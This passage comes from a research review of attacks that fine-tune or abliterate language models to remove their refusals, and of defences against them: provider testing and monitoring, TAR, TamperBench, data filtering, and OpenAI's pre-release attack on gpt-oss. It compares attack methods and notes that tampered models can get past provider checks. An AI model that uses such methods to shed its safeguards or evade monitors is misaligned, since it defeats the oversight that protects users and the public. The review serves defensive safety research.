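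*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, June 2026) examines a more ordinary risk. Companies fine-tune assistants to be warm, and warm assistants tend to go along with whatever the user wants. Cheung and Yang rewrote the training conversations so that the user is blunt, sceptical and resistant to social pressure (psychologists call this low agreeableness) and the assistant is warm and calming. The model is therefore trained on warm replies to users who aren't agreeable.

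The share of harmful requests that each model answered was as follows.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary warmth training | Blunt user only | Blunt user, warm assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 38.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7% | 56.3% | 22.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3% | 49.0% | 35.7% | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7% | 36.0% | 32.3% | 26.7% |

The full method beat ordinary warmth training on all four models, but only Llama's improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Two of the models still answered harmful requests slightly more often than before any fine-tuning, despite the paper's statement that all four improved. Changing only the user's side was safer on three models, but it mostly failed to make the assistant warmer. The full method also lowered MMLU scores by 1.5 to 3.9 percentage points.

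Cheung and Yang counted any answer with a stock refusal phrase as safe, and some of their safe answers are odd. In one sample conversation about a security tool, the model answers five different questions, including harmless ones, with nearly the same introduction to the tool. It avoids the harmful request at the end mostly because it doesn't answer any of the questions.

This method could help an honest customer who wants a friendly assistant, but it gives a provider little protection against an attacker, who chooses the training data and has no reason to make it safer.

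### Testing the finished model

A test of the finished model measures the result of training, regardless of which examples were used. Researchers outside OpenAI have found evidence that its test has stopped harmful models. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on datasets in which up to 2% of the examples were harmful, OpenAI evaluated the fine-tuned models and disabled some of them. OpenAI did not evaluate the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and both picked up a moderate amount of harmful behaviour.

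The evaluation was less consistent about political bias. OpenAI blocked a version of GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on hostile commentary about a politician but allowed the GPT-4o version, even though it had become strongly biased. OpenAI may not have included political bias among the harms it tested for.

The form of the test questions also matters. Qi and colleagues found that an attacker can get a harmful model past a provider's checks, as did Bowen and colleagues. The attacked models that Egler and colleagues studied looked fairly safe when asked harmful questions directly. A provider has an advantage because it holds the training data and can put its test questions in the same form, with the customer's own system prompt. Testing an obedient persona this way would probably reveal much of the damage.

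The provider then has to decide how many harmful answers to allow, but no cutoff separates attackers from honest customers. In the 2023 experiments, a provider with a 10% limit would have allowed GPT-3.5 Turbo after three epochs on the persona examples (7.3%) and blocked it after one epoch on Alpaca (31.8%). Blocking the Alpaca version might still be right, since it was less safe, but its score wouldn't show that the customer meant harm.

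Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 jobs are attacks, and the check catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the other jobs. It raises about 209 alarms, of which 9 are real. If the provider rejects every flagged job, it turns away about 200 honest customers to stop nine attackers. A milder response would be to train the flagged model on a few examples of refusals and test it again, which would cost very little.

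### Watching the model in use

The persona attack can involve nothing openly harmful until someone asks the fine-tuned model for help with something harmful. The provider still runs the model at that point, so it can check both the request and the answer. If it uses a separate filter, the customer's training has not changed the filter's weights.

This looks like a strong position, but the published rates provide little evidence either way. Qi, Panda and colleagues; Wang, Li and colleagues; and Zhang and colleagues all scored the fine-tuned model's own answers, so their figures don't show how many of those answers a filter would have stopped.

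A monitor could also read the model's internal activations, which still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in the identity-trained Llama 2. But Mishra and colleagues found weaknesses in such readings, so a filter that reads the text seems safer for a model that may no longer refuse harmful requests.

Monitoring conversations raises privacy concerns for the customer's users rather than the customer. A clinic may have removed names from its training examples, but its patients can still type personal details into the chat. Filters also flag some harmless conversations, and because they check every exchange, a small error rate can affect many people.

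It is unclear who is responsible for harm that providers fail to prevent. Zhang et al. and Liu et al. hold the provider responsible because it trains and hosts the model. In 2023, Qi et al. were unsure that anyone would be liable under the law of the time, and thought that a customer's fine-tuning might break the causal link between the original developer and the harm. They advised that a company building a tutoring app for schoolchildren should invest as much in safety as the developer had, and not rely on the refusals that came with the model.

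## Can models with public weights be protected?

No published method reliably keeps refusals in a model that an attacker can download and retrain, at least not without making the model much less useful. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data withstands retraining better, but it only limits what the model knows and doesn't make it refuse.

### What a developer gives up

The protections for fine-tuning services all depend on the provider holding the weights. Someone who downloads an open model runs it on their own hardware, so the developer can't see the training data or the conversations. Any filter released with the model is a separate program that the downloader can leave out. If researchers later find a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work.

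The developer also has to release the safeguard before attacks on it begin, so attackers can study it and try as many methods as they like. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, 40 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. After one success, the attacker can publish the altered weights for anyone to use.

Under these conditions, attackers have little reason to use an identity-shifting attack. Its harmless examples help get past a provider's screening, but nobody screens the data used to fine-tune an open model. Attackers can train directly on harmful answers, which removed more refusals than the same number of persona examples in Zhang and colleagues' tests. They can also use abliteration, which requires no training examples. Persona training is still an option for someone who wants the character itself or has no harmful answers to train on.

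### Twenty-one models, nine kinds of tampering

Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. In tests by outside teams, the best defence withstood only several hundred steps, according to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues. Hossain's team built TamperBench to test models with and without such defences in a consistent way.

The main comparison covers 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence. The comparison uses nine kinds of tampering. Two are fine-tuning on harmless data, with and without LoRA, and represent accidental damage. Six use harmful examples, either plain or with variations in wording, style or language. The last alters the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing the weights.

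For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues selected the most harmful result that lost no more than 10% on MMLU-Pro. Without that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. MMLU-Pro is a fair stand-in for other abilities. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for conversation, mathematics, programming and following instructions each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

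Every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

| Attack with harmful examples | Average score across the 21 models |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak wording that sets the model's goals against each other | 0.84 |
| Plain examples, full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| Plain examples, LoRA | 0.81 |
| Examples with a hidden trigger | 0.79 |
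| Examples in other languages | 0.76 |
| Examples in an altered style | 0.76 |

The differences are small, so an attacker doesn't need to know which method is best. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, though much less. The attack on internal representations had comparatively mild effects on the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

A lower score can reflect worse answers rather than more refusals. The smallest pretrained Qwen3 model averaged 0.76 under the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the two refused about equally often (12% and 10%), and the smaller model scored lower because its answers were worse.

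None of the nine attacks uses abliteration or trains an obedient persona. This hardly affects the main result, because adding attacks to the suite could raise a model's worst-case score but not lower it.

### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known attempt to make refusals last is Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and repeat the following steps:

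1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how harmful the attacked copy has become.
3. Calculate which change to the copy's weights would make it safer, and apply that change to the original model instead.
4. Adjust the original so that it still predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text stay close to their starting values.
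5. Discard the copy and simulate another attack.

Together, the steps minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the original's weights, $a(\theta)$ is its weights after a simulated attack $a$, and $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over attacks. $L_{\text{TR}}$ measures the harm left after the attack, $L_{\text{retain}}$ measures the loss of ordinary ability, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between them.

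Suppose a model has a single weight and refuses whenever that weight is below 0, and an attack always adds 3 to it. Ordinary refusal training might leave the weight at −1, so the attack moves it to 2 and the model stops refusing. To prevent this, the trainer repeatedly tests the attack, sees that a lower weight would be safer after it, and lowers the original weight. After enough rounds the original weight is −4, so the attack raises it only to −1 and the model still refuses. But an attack that adds 5 would succeed, and a weight of −4 may be worse for everything else the model does.

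The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to suppress dangerous knowledge, they first tried to maximize the attacker's training loss. The model learned to raise that loss sharply in the first few steps, but the attack then recovered. Training the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over the possible next words worked better, and it eventually held the attacker back at every step.

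They tested the result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge, where guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | No defence | Best of four other methods, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other knowledge, before and after adding TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
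| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The suppression survived most attacks, but accuracy on unrelated questions fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR protected refusals much less effectively, and this is the relevant result here because fine-tuning a model into an obedient persona targets its refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the ordinary model complied with 72.5% of jailbreak attempts and the TAR version with 63.9%. Before any attack, the TAR version scored 6.3 out of 10 for conversation on MT-Bench, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

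Outside tests were less favourable. Hossain and colleagues attacked a version that Tamirisa and colleagues had published. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, and after malicious attacks it still refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. However, even before any attack it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but it still scored only 24% with a judge that ignored format. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) is similarly negative about TAR and about SEAM, a newer defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire.

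### Where tuned defences helped

Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences on two Llama models and one Qwen model. Four of them, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two chat models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, yet those models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

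Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues gave two of them a fairer trial. They used a short attack in which only 2% of the training data was harmful, searched for the settings that best resisted it, and then searched again for the strongest attack on the result. These were the clearest improvements:

| Defence | Model | Harmfulness without defence | With tuned defence |
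|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster | Llama-3-8B, pretrained only | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| A version of TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Tuning also reduced the loss of general ability in five of six cases, but every configuration still scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

A determined attacker has no reason to use the weak attack. But a company might retrain an open model on customer messages without noticing that a few are harmful, and a tuned defence could prevent some of that accidental damage. Providers of fine-tuning services could also use it alongside their other checks.

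### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Fine-tuning on ten persona examples works because the model already knows how to answer the harmful requests. A developer could make sure that it never learns how. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without texts related to biological threats.

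The filter flags every document that contains at least two terms from a list. The strict version removes all flagged documents, which made up 8% to 9% of the total. In the milder version, a classifier reviews the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and restores the ones it judges harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP's biology questions to test what the models had learned. They found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full test, so they kept only questions that can't be answered with such shortcuts. Results from the full test, such as the accuracies in Dombrowski and colleagues' safety gap study, may therefore overstate what small models know. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge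 was about as good as the unfiltered model's.

The filtered models also withstood far more fine-tuning than models with other defences have. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps, and they resisted better than the alternatives in all but one comparison. Training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the filtered knowledge, but the same harmless training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

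O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run 100 could probably run more. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting data. The public WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless substitutes for truly dangerous material, which would probably be harder to collect.

A more basic problem with filtering is that models can still use information they are given later. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well, so a model with a search tool could look up what it never learned. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage may not need the model much.

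Filtering training data also does little to make models refuse harmful requests. When other teams removed toxic and harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas willingness to comply doesn't depend on particular facts. Training an obedient persona should therefore work as well on a filtered model as on any other. The model would agree to help with a biological weapon but give poor advice. It could still help fully with fraud or harassment, which require little specialised knowledge.

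OpenAI's experience suggests that partial filtering may achieve little. When preparing gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, the company used roughly half as much data from several biology datasets and filtered out some hazardous material. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss and o4-mini not to refuse, then compared them on biology tests. The two did about equally well, although o4-mini, which has similar general ability, was trained without that reduction. This is consistent with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly everything on the subject, because a model can still learn a fact when only half the documents containing it are removed.

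A recent commercial example concerns hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

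| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight rival) | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro on its product site, Kimi, as K3 with more post-training, so the company probably removed the material only from that later stage. Hacking also draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Someone with enough hardware might restore the missing skill with more training, and the published scores don't measure how hard that would be.

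### Attacking the model before release

A developer that can't prevent tampering can at least test what a tampered version could do. Testing only the safeguarded version wouldn't show this, so OpenAI ran its own fine-tuning attack on gpt-oss before releasing it.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They rewarded the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusals fell to nearly 0% without a large loss of general ability. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity, using a terminal.

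In biology, the training raised many scores, partly because the model no longer refused. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's four tests and trailed it on the other three. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two scored about the same on average, and gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In cybersecurity, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The original model had never refused those tasks, and most failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools. On simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints.

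OpenAI used o3 as the safety benchmark because o3 fell short of the level the company calls High risk. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, and it released the weights.

The test may have understated the worst case, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried putting back the biology texts that had been filtered out. But the comparison with rival open models probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rivals the same training.

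They also raise a problem with judging each release against what is already public. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every one passes, but the series can still reach a level of danger that nobody would have accepted in one step. They therefore recommend also considering a model's absolute capability. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach High risk. Their results are for a model from 2025, so they are weak evidence about whether the open models of late 2026 would pass.

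### Models without refusals in circulation

People already share unrestricted models openly. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the site had about 3.27 million public model repositories in November. The tagged models make up about 0.2% of that total. Uploaders choose the tags, so the count misses untagged models, and it may include many copies of the same model.

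Nobody appears to have published how many of the 6,500 were made by abliteration and how many by persona training or other fine-tuning. Two of the three tags indicate abliteration, since Heretic is a tool that automates it, but "uncensored" could mean any method. Abliteration is probably common because it needs no training data, but the tags aren't enough to confirm that.

Some uploaders advertise how rarely their models refuse harmful requests. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes altered versions of the open-weight model GLM-5.3, including one whose maker says it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. The report also cites Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. With its safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request in the test.

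### The case for and against release

Much of what researchers know about fine-tuning attacks comes from open-weight models. Leong et al. needed the weights to trace the harm signal through Llama 2, and Arditi et al. needed them to find the refusal direction in 13 models. O'Brien et al. and Tamirisa et al. both acknowledge that open weights also lower costs for users and keep a few companies from controlling the technology.

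One argument for removing a model's refusals is that security staff need to study attacks to stop them, and a model that declines to discuss malware is little help. Alan Woodward, a security expert, accepts that unrestricted models help these professionals investigate flaws, but he also sees clear risks in giving the models away. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research.

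Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, replies that the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks and that developers lose control of a model once the model is released. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, warns that open models are now almost as good as the best closed ones, so anyone, whatever their intentions, can have that ability without safeguards.

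The two sides partly disagree about facts that nobody has measured well. The number of tagged models doesn't show who downloads them or why, and Weidmann gives no figures to support his view of demand. It also matters how much an altered model adds to what a criminal could already do. A model that writes fraudulent emails adds little if dozens of other models can write them too, but one that finds new software flaws may add a great deal.

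A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, which is one reason to wait. But waiting leaves defenders without the model, while attackers may have other tools. Arditi has called for a middle course, in which researchers look for ways to customise models without removing nearly all their limits.

### Rules for people who modify models

Hugging Face's policy prohibits content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code, according to a copy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The policy clearly covers a model advertised for breaking into systems. It is less clear whether it covers a general model whose refusals have been removed, because that model will write malware only if someone asks. In October 2026 the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive cyber operations,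 but left up other versions from the same developer that were described as unrestricted or abliterated.

Platforms can also require users to accept a licence or request access before downloading. These steps may deter casual misuse and record who downloaded the model, but they don't control what happens to copies elsewhere.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, among other duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the duties cover only the modification.

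Removing refusals takes far less computing power than a third of the original training. For a given model, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens, so a third of the training in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment would be about 183 billion tokens. Their 10,000-step attack used 305 million tokens, about one six-hundredth as many, and ten persona examples contain perhaps a few thousand. Almost nobody who makes an open model obedient would therefore count as a provider under this rule, although other laws still apply to what they do with the model.

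The original developer may carry more of the legal risk. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that developers have a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and could be liable if malicious users can easily adapt a model to cause such harm. TamperBench makes it hard for a developer to claim that the loss of refusals was unforeseeable. It is less clear what would count as a reasonable precaution, since none of the defences tested has withstood a full-strength attack.
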